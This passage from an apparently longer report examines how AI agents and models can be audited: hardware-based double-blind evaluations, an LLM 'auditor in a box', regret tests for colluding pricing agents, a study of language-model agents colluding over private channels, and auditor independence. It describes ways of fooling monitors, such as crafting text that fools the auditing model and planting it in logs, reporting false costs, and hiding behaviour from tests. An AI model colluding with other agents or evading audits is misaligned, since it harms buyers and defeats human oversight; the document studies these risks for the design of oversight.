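The most prominent test of the hardware approach so far involved a Google model. An outside evaluator normally has to send its test questions to the company that owns the model, which could then prepare the model for them, unless the company hands over the model instead. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind and its partners had avoided both disclosures by running the test inside protected hardware in Google's cloud.

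OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the PySyft software, reports two evaluations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only public stand-ins, including the old model GPT-2.

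Google and its partners published the method but no scores. MINT Research, which summarised AVERI's account and the joint technical report, says that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, then gave Google a confidential report.

Google also wanted to keep some of its code secret, but the evaluators had to approve the code before it ran, in case it copied their prompts and sent them out. Rival firms would face the same problem. The designers let a company black out parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can reach the network, so an evaluator can approve them without reading them. In the pilot, adapting all of Google's code was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some that it could neither inspect nor restrict in this way.

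Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, according to MINT Research, so the evaluators still had to trust the company whose model they were testing. Two rivals would probably insist on hardware that neither ran. The computing overhead was estimated at under 5%, and the larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

Both evaluations tested how a model responds to safety prompts. Neither audited an agent that deals with rivals, and the evaluators were not competing with Google. The hardware produced the evidence by running the model on the prompts. In the timber dispute, the evidence already exists in logs that the firms kept on their own machines, and protected hardware cannot correct a log that was false when it arrived.

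### An auditor in a box

A prototype called an "auditor in a box" is designed for two parties that distrust each other. It runs an openly available language model inside protected hardware. The parties first sign a plan that lists the data each will supply, the exact code and prompts to run, and the output each will receive. They then send their encrypted data, and the box runs only the signed plan. The output can be as little as a yes or no.

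A and the builder could use such a box to ask whether A held a higher bid when it withdrew its offer. Because the box contains a language model, they could also ask whether A's agent had misled the builder, without defining "misled" mathematically.

The prototype's designers acknowledge several limits. Attackers can sometimes extract secrets from protected hardware, for example by measuring how it behaves while it runs. The model can also make mistakes. Since anyone can download it, a dishonest firm could test text on its own copy until it found some that reliably fooled the model, then plant that text in its log.

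The design lets a firm appeal a false accusation by giving the box more evidence. A guilty firm could abuse this by appealing repeatedly with slightly different evidence until the box cleared it, so the designers propose a public list of every appeal, including failed ones.

The box also cannot detect whether a firm has submitted all its records. The designers suggest that a human auditor with wide access should choose the questions, connect the box to the firm's real systems and return regularly to check that it is still connected. The box would then save the auditor work between visits but not replace them. So far the prototype has run only example plans and has not audited agents that deal with rivals.

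Rivals would also need to limit how many questions they ask. A single yes or no reveals very little, but a series of answers can reveal an exact figure. If the builder could keep asking whether A's lowest price was above an amount, choosing a new amount each time, 14 answers would be enough to find that price among all 10,000 from £0.01 to £100.00.

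## Testing pricing agents for collusion from their data

Even complete and honest records may contain no sign that pricing agents are colluding. Suppose two websites sell similar phone cases, which cost them £2 each. Each website charges £10 and sells 4 an hour, for a profit of £32. If one cuts its price to £8 while its rival stays at £10, it sells 6 and earns £36. But if the rival's agent always matches the cut an hour later, each website then sells 5 at £8 and earns £30. The website that cut its price earns £4 more for one hour and £2 less in every hour after that. If both agents have learned this from experience, they will stay at £10 without ever having sent each other a message.

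US courts generally do not punish sellers for keeping prices high together unless the sellers expressly agreed to do so. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that courts find it hard to tell silent collusion from each firm sensibly allowing for what the others will do. When pricing agents collude without an agreement, an auditor who searches the sellers' records for one will find nothing, so the conduct rule has to define a breach by the prices themselves.

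### High prices without an agreement

Much of the early evidence comes from Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues simulated Q-learning sellers told only to maximise their own profits, and they learned to raise prices and keep them high. Assad and colleagues found that petrol prices in Germany rose substantially where two competing stations had both switched to pricing software. Other researchers doubt that the simulated programs had learned to collude. Abada and Lambin showed that similarly high prices can result when programs do not experiment enough.

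Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, ran a simpler simulation that supports the doubters' explanation but still ends in high prices. Two sellers, with unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20, each chose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95. Each seller's program kept a running score for every price, based on its own profits, and usually charged the price with the best score, but one time in a hundred it tried a random price. After a million rounds, most of the 100 runs had settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Both sellers earned 6–7% more than they would have under competition. The programs could not threaten each other because they did not track each other's prices, and Hartline and colleagues attribute the high prices to inaccurate scores.

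Buyers pay too much whether high prices result from a threat or a mistake. Language models can also keep prices high, as GPT-5.4 mini did in Anto and Vazquez's simulated markets.

### Measuring regret

Hartline and colleagues propose testing whether each seller charges its most profitable price, given its rivals' prices. A website that stays at £10 while its rival charges £10 gives up £4 an hour that it could earn by undercutting, and this lost profit is called its regret. The test uses "calibrated" regret. To calculate it, the auditor considers replacing each price the seller used with a different one, for example every £10 with £8 and every £6 with £7, and finds the set of replacements that would have raised the seller's profit most.

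For each pair of prices p and q, the auditor calculates the average gain from charging q whenever the agent would have charged p:

G(p, q) = average over all rounds of π(p) × [(q − c) × x(q) − (p − c) × x(p)]

Here π(p) is the probability that the agent gave to price p in that round, c is the unit cost, and x(q) is the number of sales at price q. The calibrated regret is then

R = the sum, over every price p, of the largest G(p, q).

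If the website always charges £10, then G(10, 8) = (8 − 2) × 6 − (10 − 2) × 4 = 36 − 32 = 4.

In each round, the agent has to record the probability it gave to every possible price, the price it drew, and how much it sold. The auditor also needs to know that the agent drew its prices with the stated probabilities, which a seller could prove by committing to the probabilities cryptographically before each draw. The auditor does not need the source code or the rivals' records.

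No seller can record what it would have sold at a price it did not charge, so the auditor estimates this from the agent's occasional experiments. If the agent charges £8 with 5% probability and sells 6 cases when it does, the auditor counts those sales as 6 / 0.05 = 120 cases and counts zero for £8 in the other rounds. Over many rounds, these counts average 6 cases per round.

### The pass rule and the data it needs

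The auditor chooses a target regret, r, and a range of costs that the seller might plausibly have. The test then has three steps:

1. Estimate the regret at every cost in the range and keep the lowest figure.
2. Add an error margin, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows and as the agent experiments more.
3. Pass the seller if the total is no more than 2r.

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the auditor accepts. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. A seller with too little data also fails because the error margin alone exceeds 2r, so sellers have to prove that they are competing.

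According to Hartline and colleagues, this number of rounds is enough:

T = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × P / r)² × (1/m + 1)²

Suppose each round is one visitor, who buys at most one case. The agent chooses from five possible prices, the highest of which is £10, and gives each price a probability of at least 2% in every round. With a target regret of £1 and an error rate of 5%, the auditor needs about 90 million rounds to test the agent for collusion. A marketplace with a million visitors a day would collect that much data in three months, but a small shop with 1,000 a day would need about 246 years.

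Halving the target regret to 50p quadruples the requirement to about 360 million rounds. The lower target may also require agents to experiment less. With five prices and a minimum probability of 2% for each, an ordinary agent would have to choose its price at random for a tenth of visitors, which could raise its regret by as much as £1. If the auditor also halves the minimum probability to keep this increase within the new target, the test needs 1.4 billion rounds. The test is therefore practical only for very busy online markets, at least until somebody finds a more efficient version.

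The test can also fail an honest seller whose agent is bad at pricing. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable because good pricing algorithms are readily available. A harder objection is that the website in the opening example has a sound commercial reason not to cut its price, because it expects its rival to match the cut. The test is designed to ignore that expectation. This makes it stricter than current US law, so a regulator would probably need new powers to impose it. A marketplace could adopt it sooner by requiring sellers to pass it before using the site.

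### Prices the agent never tries

The 2024 test works only if the agent sometimes charges every possible price. Many sellers would refuse to allow this, perhaps because they always charge £7.99 and never £8. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues removed this requirement by having the auditor assume the worst about any price the agent never tries. The worst case is limited because customers buy no more when the price rises, so sales at £8 cannot exceed sales at the next lower price the agent has tried.

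If the website sells 6 cases at £7.99, the auditor assumes that it would also have sold 6 at £8, so skipping £8 makes almost no difference to the measured regret. If the next lower price it has tried is £7, at which it sells 7, the auditor assumes 7 sales at £8. That would give a profit of £42, so the regret of charging £10 appears to be £10 instead of £4. If the website has tried nothing below £10, its regret appears even higher, because the auditor assumes the highest possible sales at £8. The refinement therefore lets sellers skip some prices but not avoid experiments entirely. Hartline and colleagues call this highest regret consistent with the data "pessimistic" calibrated regret. They prove that no test that reliably detects lasting regret can be more lenient.

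The refined version also works without the agent's exact probabilities if the agent changes its pricing slowly. The auditor then uses the share of rounds in which the agent charged each price over a short period. Under either version, a pass covers only the period that the auditor examined. If an agent secretly tossed a coin at the start to decide whether to collude, and the result was to compete, the seller would deserve to pass on that data. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test of the data alone can measure what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way.

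### Why one best price is too weak a standard

Many learning programs are designed to meet a weaker standard, under which no single fixed price would have earned more than the prices they charged. Suppose the website charges £10 on busy days and £6 on quiet days, and half of all days are busy. The table gives its hourly profit at each price, with sales in brackets.

| | £6 | £8 | £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
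| Busy days | £28 (7) | £36 (6) | £32 (4) |
| Quiet days | £24 (6) | £18 (3) | £8 (1) |

The website earns an average of £28 an hour. It would earn £26 if it always charged £6, £27 if it always charged £8, and £20 if it always charged £10. The website therefore meets the weaker standard, even though it charges too much on every busy day. Its calibrated regret is £2 an hour, because replacing £10 with £8 would add £4 an hour on half of the days.

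The weaker standard also fails when sellers know nothing special about their customers. Many common learning agents favour whichever price would have earned the most in total so far, so a rival who can influence those totals can influence what the agent charges. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which a rival does this. Both sellers charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than they could under competition. But in the long run neither would have earned noticeably more by charging any single price throughout, so an auditor using the weaker standard would pass both.

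Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a rival can also steer an agent with low calibrated regret. The rival then has calibrated regret itself, because two sellers cannot both have none while keeping prices above the competitive level. To catch the rival, the auditor has to test every seller in the market, including those whose agents do not seem to be steering any others.

### How a false cost defeats the test

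The auditor uses the cost in its range that is most favourable to the seller, so it can clear a colluding seller if the range is too wide. The table shows the results when the website charges £10 and the auditor accepts different unit costs.

| Unit cost | Profit at £10 (4 sold) | Profit at £8 (6 sold) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 (true) | £32 | £36 | £4 |
| £3 | £28 | £30 | £2 |
| £4 | £24 | £24 | None |
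| £5 | £20 | £18 | None |

If the website claims that a case costs it £5, charging £10 looks like its best option, so it passes the test. The auditor can prevent this without knowing the exact cost. Evidence that a case costs no more than £3 would show a regret of at least £2.

The problem can arise even when no seller lies about its costs. In the Q-learning simulation, Hartline and colleagues gave each program its true cost. At seller 1's true cost of 0.10, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, the estimate was about 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would have cleared a seller that was charging too much. This comparison leaves out the error margin, which the full test includes. With 19 prices and so few experiments, a million rounds would have been far too little data for any seller to pass that test.

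Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, and requiring outside vendors of pricing software to log the cost that each seller enters. An auditor could use the log to catch a seller that entered a cost of £2 but reported £5 to the auditor. The log would not help if the seller gave the same false figure of £5 in both places, so the auditor should also get invoices directly from suppliers and compare them with what similar sellers pay.

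The conduct rule also has to say what counts as a cost. The relevant figure is the extra cost of supplying one more case. The website could raise its stated cost from £2 to £5 by adding £3 per case for office rent, but selling more cases would not increase the rent. The test also assumes that the extra cost per case stays the same throughout. If a supplier raises its price halfway through the year, the auditor should test the two halves separately, and each half needs enough data.

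### Comparing messages with actions

Some agents talk to each other, and an auditor might hope to catch collusion by reading their messages. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well messages match actions in teams of language-model agents. The teams worked on simulated tasks such as transferring hospital patients, dividing up software jobs and scheduling meetings. The agents in each team shared a goal and discussed their plans before acting. The researchers then gave two agents in each team a private channel.

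Nakamura and colleagues measured actions by calculating how much more reward each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair had an advantage if its members missed out on less reward than the rest of the team. The researchers measured messages by having GPT-5.4 score the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. They compared both measures with those of teams without a private channel.

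| Effect of the private channel | Pair received ordinary instructions | Researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage increased | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The result for ordinary instructions is weak evidence of collusion. The advantage rose with the private channel in 11 of 19 models, only slightly more than the half or so expected by chance if the channel made no difference. The channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, so any effect may not be due to secrecy.

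The mismatch between messages and actions is more useful to an auditor. Models with more suspicious messages did not tend to gain larger advantages; the correlation was slightly negative in both groups. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but then often choose innocent actions. Other pairs gained an advantage without saying anything the judge found suspicious. An auditor who read only the messages would accuse some harmless agents and miss some harmful ones.

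In the hospital task, a pair's success depended on opportunity as well as intent. Pairs that included the agent in control of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments, so an auditor with limited time should watch agents with that kind of control most closely.

The method does not transfer directly to competing sellers. Nakamura and colleagues knew the team's proper goal and which two agents might be colluding, whereas rival sellers have no common goal and an auditor rarely knows who is in a cartel. In Colosseum, a pair that has less regret than its teammates may be exploiting them, but in a pricing audit high regret is the warning sign, because a colluding seller passes up the immediate profit from undercutting its rival. The team tasks also required only one round of decisions, so they could not show whether agents learn to keep prices high over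 time.

### Data rules and tests before launch

Testing conduct is one of three main ways to control pricing agents. A regulator or marketplace can also restrict the data that competitors' agents share, or require each agent to pass a test before its operator may use it.

| Method | What the auditor examines | Collusion it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of conduct | Prices, probabilities, sales and costs | Prices that fit a falsely high cost |
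| Rule on shared data | The data that goes into the software | High prices that agents learn from their own sales |
| Test before launch | The agent's code, or its responses to trial markets | Conduct that appears only in the real market |

A rule on shared data is much easier to check than regret, and it suits a market where many competitors buy software from one vendor. It would have made no difference in the Q-learning simulation, where each seller used only its own prices and sales. For rented housing, though, a data rule may be the only practical choice. Even a landlord that repriced 1,000 flats every day would produce only 365,000 rounds a year, and would need 246 years to reach the 90 million in the earlier example.

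Tests before launch can miss collusion that an agent learns later. A Q-learning seller starts out knowing nothing about its market, so on its first day it would not yet have learned to overcharge. Hartline and colleagues add that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a pricing agent might meet, and that a dishonest seller can hide bad behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. A launch test could still catch an agent that colludes from the start, and a certificate based on the test could keep that agent out of the market.

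Chassang and Ortner suggest requiring the seller to attach a second program that adjusts the agent's prices as it runs, to keep the agent's regret low. The auditor could then focus on whether that program was working and whether anyone had disabled it. San Francisco has gone further and banned automated rent-setting. A ban is easy to understand, but Hartline and colleagues object that it also excludes software that would make the market more competitive.

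### The RealPage settlement

RealPage, which recommends rents to competing landlords, now operates under a rule on shared data as part of its settlement with the US government. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the terms.

The settlement sets different rules for the data RealPage uses to train its models and the data its software uses to recommend rents. RealPage may train the models on old records from competing landlords, within limits, but the models may not pick out local effects in an area smaller than a state. When the software recommends a rent, it generally may not use one landlord's private data to advise another. But if a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building,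 RealPage may fill the gap with another landlord's data from outside the building's metropolitan area.

The ban on using competitors' data for recommendations does not cover "Owner Inputted Data", which is information a landlord enters into the software about a competitor's property. If a landlord learned a rival's actual rents over lunch and typed them in, RealPage could not train its models on them or show them to other landlords, but the software could apparently use them to advise that landlord. The American Antitrust Institute asked the government how much of this data RealPage may use and why that is consistent with the settlement's aims, in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026). The government told the court that the deal fully resolves its concerns, according to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026). A monitor could reduce the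 risk by asking landlords where such entries came from.

Other terms cover how the software works. If it limits how far a recommended rent can fall in a day, it must limit daily rises to the same percentage. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make the recommendations hard to reject. An examiner can check these rules from the software's settings.

The Justice Department chooses the monitor, subject to the court's approval. RealPage may suggest three candidates, but the department does not have to pick any of them. RealPage pays the monitor, who may:

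- inspect the software's code and the documents that show how RealPage trains its models and how they set rents
- interview employees, whom RealPage may not punish for talking
- hire experts at RealPage's expense
- speak to the judge privately.

RealPage can object to the monitor's actions only for malfeasance, and a dispute over the scope of the monitor's job does not count as malfeasance. The monitor writes a work plan every year, which the department must approve. The first report is due six months after the department approves the first plan, and further reports follow annually. The reports go to the department and generally stay confidential, so renters and landlords may never learn what the monitor found.

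RealPage must also appoint a compliance officer, who checks compliance with some of the rules twice a year. Each year its chief lawyer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company has followed the rules on data and software features. These statements come from the company, but they are definite enough for the monitor to test.

The monitor's listed tasks do not include checking whether rents have become competitive. RealPage could obey every data rule while landlords' software learned from each landlord's own records to keep rents high. The settlement allows the department to reopen the case within five years if it decides that the terms have not fully remedied the harm. It would have to show the court a reasonable probability that they have not, and a study of rents could help.

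The government has also pursued the landlords who use such software. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a property manager, requires the company to give the department 30 days' notice before it starts using another firm's pricing software, and to submit a certificate from the vendor that the software follows the rules. RealPage's products need no certificate once the court has entered the RealPage judgment. For any other product, the vendor is certifying its own software, so the certificate is no substitute for an outside audit.

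RealPage's settlement did not end the wider dispute. North Carolina's own case was still active in May 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. In October a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). California and New York passed laws against rent-setting software in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that a growing number of cities, including Philadelphia and Seattle, had done the same.

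## Choosing and paying the auditor

RealPage pays the monitor that examines its software, but the Justice Department chooses that monitor. Who appoints an auditor and who pays it are separate decisions, and sawmills A and B have to make both before anyone opens their auctioneer's records. An auditor that hopes the auctioneer will hire it next year has a reason to overlook the missing £4.

### Who appoints

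| Who appoints | Advantage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | It can start quickly and pick someone who understands its software | It can pick a lenient auditor and drop a strict one |
| A regulator | It has no share in the agent's profits and may be able to punish a breach | Officials may choose on political grounds or lack the expertise to choose well |
| A lottery | Nobody can pick a friend, and a reputation for leniency brings in no work | The winner may not know the system, or may already work for a rival |
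| The rivals, jointly | Each can block an auditor it distrusts | They may all prefer a lenient one |

Joint appointment would probably suit the sawmills, since neither would trust an auditor the other had picked. They could list five candidates and each strike out two, with no vote for the auctioneer. If they strike four different names, one candidate remains, and neither mill ranks that candidate in its bottom two. If they strike any of the same names, they can draw lots among the remaining candidates.

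Letting the parties strike out candidates for auditor would work badly in an audit for market collusion. Two landlords whose pricing agents keep rents high would both strike out the strictest candidates, and their tenants would have no say. A regulator or another outside party should appoint the auditor instead.

Regulators also have preferences about who does the auditing. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that US officials had distrusted the groups best suited to reviewing AI models because of their supposed ideological leanings. A government with that distrust might pass over the most capable auditors.

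### Who pays

An operator that pays its auditor directly can threaten to stop paying, and the auditor knows this even if nobody mentions it. The threat is weaker if the operator cannot dismiss the auditor, as in RealPage's case.

With a common pool, the operator no longer pays the auditor directly. A levy of £2 on each of the sawmills' 10,000 orders would raise £20,000, and the auditor would receive the same amount whatever it found. Someone other than the auctioneer's operator should hold the money and set the fee.

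Insurers might also pay for audits. Fortune (2026) published an argument that independent verification of AI would eventually attract insurers, as it has in other industries. An insurer that must compensate the mills for breaches has a good reason to buy an accurate audit before it sets the premium. That may change once the policy starts, because the insurer pays only for losses that somebody claims. A and B don't know about the missing £4, so they will never claim for it, and the insurer would lose money by helping an auditor find it.

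Donors can fund audits that no company wants to buy, though they are unlikely to pay for a check on timber prices. METR, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, takes no money from AI companies. It relies on individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR itself has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

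### The Gujarat experiment

Economists tested several of these choices together on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many high-polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hire and pay. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator.

Under the rules, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred from the low fees that, despite these rules, auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

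Working with the regulator, they divided 473 plants at random. A control group of 240 kept the old system, and 233 moved to a new one for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, which means they repeated the measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
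- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants without warning the auditors. The results for dust from boiler chimneys were especially bad. Auditors reported that 93% of the control plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Auditors had put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, presumably because a plant that barely passes attracts less attention than one that seems spotless. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that band.

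The table gives approximate figures for all the pollutants, calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Back-checks within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false "compliant" readings by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors under the new system still reported dust levels just below the limit at 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

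Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms also reported fewer "compliant" readings at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the new-system plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants enlarged the estimate, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

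The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

### What the experiment cannot separate

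Random assignment, central payment and back-checks came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There are good reasons to think that each would have done less alone:

- With a higher fee and no back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plants.
- With back-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have won customers.
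- With random assignment but no fixed fee, the price might not have covered the cost of measuring anything.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the other reforms, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. At the start of 2010, reported pollution at new-system plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. It had been falling until then, so the jump probably reflects more honest reporting. But the researchers did not test the other reforms without the bonus in 2010, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

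Extra inspections by the regulator's own teams did not clearly reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, gives preliminary results from a second experiment that raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspected plants received more citations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty.

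The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but say these figures are far from definitive.

### What carries over to software

Back-checks should be easier for simple software than for factory pollution. Pollution changes from day to day, so an honest reading can differ from a back-check ten days later. Two examiners who rerun the auctioneer's saved orders under the same rule should get exactly the same prices, and even a penny's difference would need explaining. An AI agent that words its offers differently on every run varies as pollution does, so examiners would have to compare averages.

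Assigning auditors at random is harder. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the sample, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it had room for. But if only three firms can examine a complicated bargaining agent and one of them advises a rival, only two are left to choose from. Each new auditor and back-checker also sees the parties' secrets.

An auditor may need weeks to learn a complicated system. Suppose that learning costs £30,000 and each yearly inspection costs £10,000. Hiring a new auditor every year costs £40,000 a year, but keeping one for three years costs an average of £20,000 a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for work like this. The auditor should know from the start when its term will end and that the operator can neither shorten nor extend it.

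The Gujarat plants also had to meet a numerical limit, and their regulator could cut off their electricity. An honest report that the auctioneer keeps £4 per order will not change much unless the mills can seize a deposit or take their trade elsewhere.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, banks combined loans into packages and paid an agency to rate each one. According to Scholl in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, when an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

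Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that commercial pressure affected ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

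An operator that shops around for an auditor can get a false result even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors independently has a 10% chance of missing a serious breach. An operator that hires one of them has a 10% chance of a clean report. If it can hire all five and publish only the best report, its chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Requiring the operator to disclose every audit it commissions would remove most of this advantage.

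In 2008, New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that banks would pay for ratings upfront. An agency could then keep its fee even if the bank disliked the rating, but the bank could still hire a different agency next time. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### A market of AI auditors

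Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, wants private auditors to compete to check AI companies. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have made a similar proposal. As Scholl describes the idea, the government sets the safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve and licenses independent verification organisations to check whether they do. An AI company that volunteers must get a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return it gets partial protection from some lawsuits. A verifier that fails to uphold the standards can lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulator can also impose meaningful penalties on the company.

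Supporters of a market for verification hope that competition will produce better ways to measure safety, and that separating technical findings from political decisions will keep politics from distorting the facts. The FRONTIER Act is a bill that would have outside experts assess whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. According to an argument in Fortune about the bill, most of the expertise is now inside the companies, and a market for verification would draw engineers and security researchers into independent work.

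Scholl thinks this would recreate the ratings agencies, which the government had also certified. If AI companies choose their verifiers, the verifiers will apply the minimum standard and compete on speed and price. Random assignment would prevent that, but he argues it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science. He also doubts that facts can be insulated from politics, and gives vaccines as an example.

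The Gujarat bonus suggests a partial answer. Plants did not choose their auditors under the new system, but auditors could still earn more by being accurate. A scheme could go further and make audit firms compete on accuracy, by giving more work to those whose findings are confirmed in back-checks. For example, the most accurate of three firms might receive 15 of 30 audits, the second 10 and the third 5, with a lottery to decide which operators each firm examines.

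This only works if someone can establish the right answer fairly soon. The sawmills' examiners can recompute a price in seconds, but nobody can back-check a prediction that an AI model will not cause a catastrophe in the next decade. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest for the catastrophic risks that the proposals are mainly about, and weaker for many of the rules that a pricing or bargaining agent has to follow.

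How strict an audit buyers want also depends on who loses from a lenient one. Buyers of a building usually want strict fire inspections, but Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer a lenient verifier because others bear part of the risk. The mills would want a strict check on their auctioneer because the money that goes missing is theirs. Landlords who profit from high rents would be happy with a lenient check on their pricing software.

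### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, several AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators examine them. These arrangements concern how companies develop AI models more than how agents deal with rivals. The evaluators mostly ask whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer's safeguards work. Even so, the parties must settle who chooses the evaluator, who pays and who controls the report.

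On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised something similar. Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first choice. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system. AFP reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for now but thought the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

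More than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on the same day. According to AFP, they wanted evaluators to meet at least three conditions:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant business with those companies.
- No payment or reward depends on what the evaluator finds.

Accenture seems to fail the second condition. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address the conflict. The third condition would need careful wording in a scheme like Gujarat's, where auditors earned a bonus for accurate readings whether or not the plant passed.

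On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

1. internal controls on its models
2. an internal team to check those controls
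3. assessments by "an independent external auditor or evaluator"
4. an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A company that signed it could choose and pay its own auditor without breaking the accord.

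#### Control of the report

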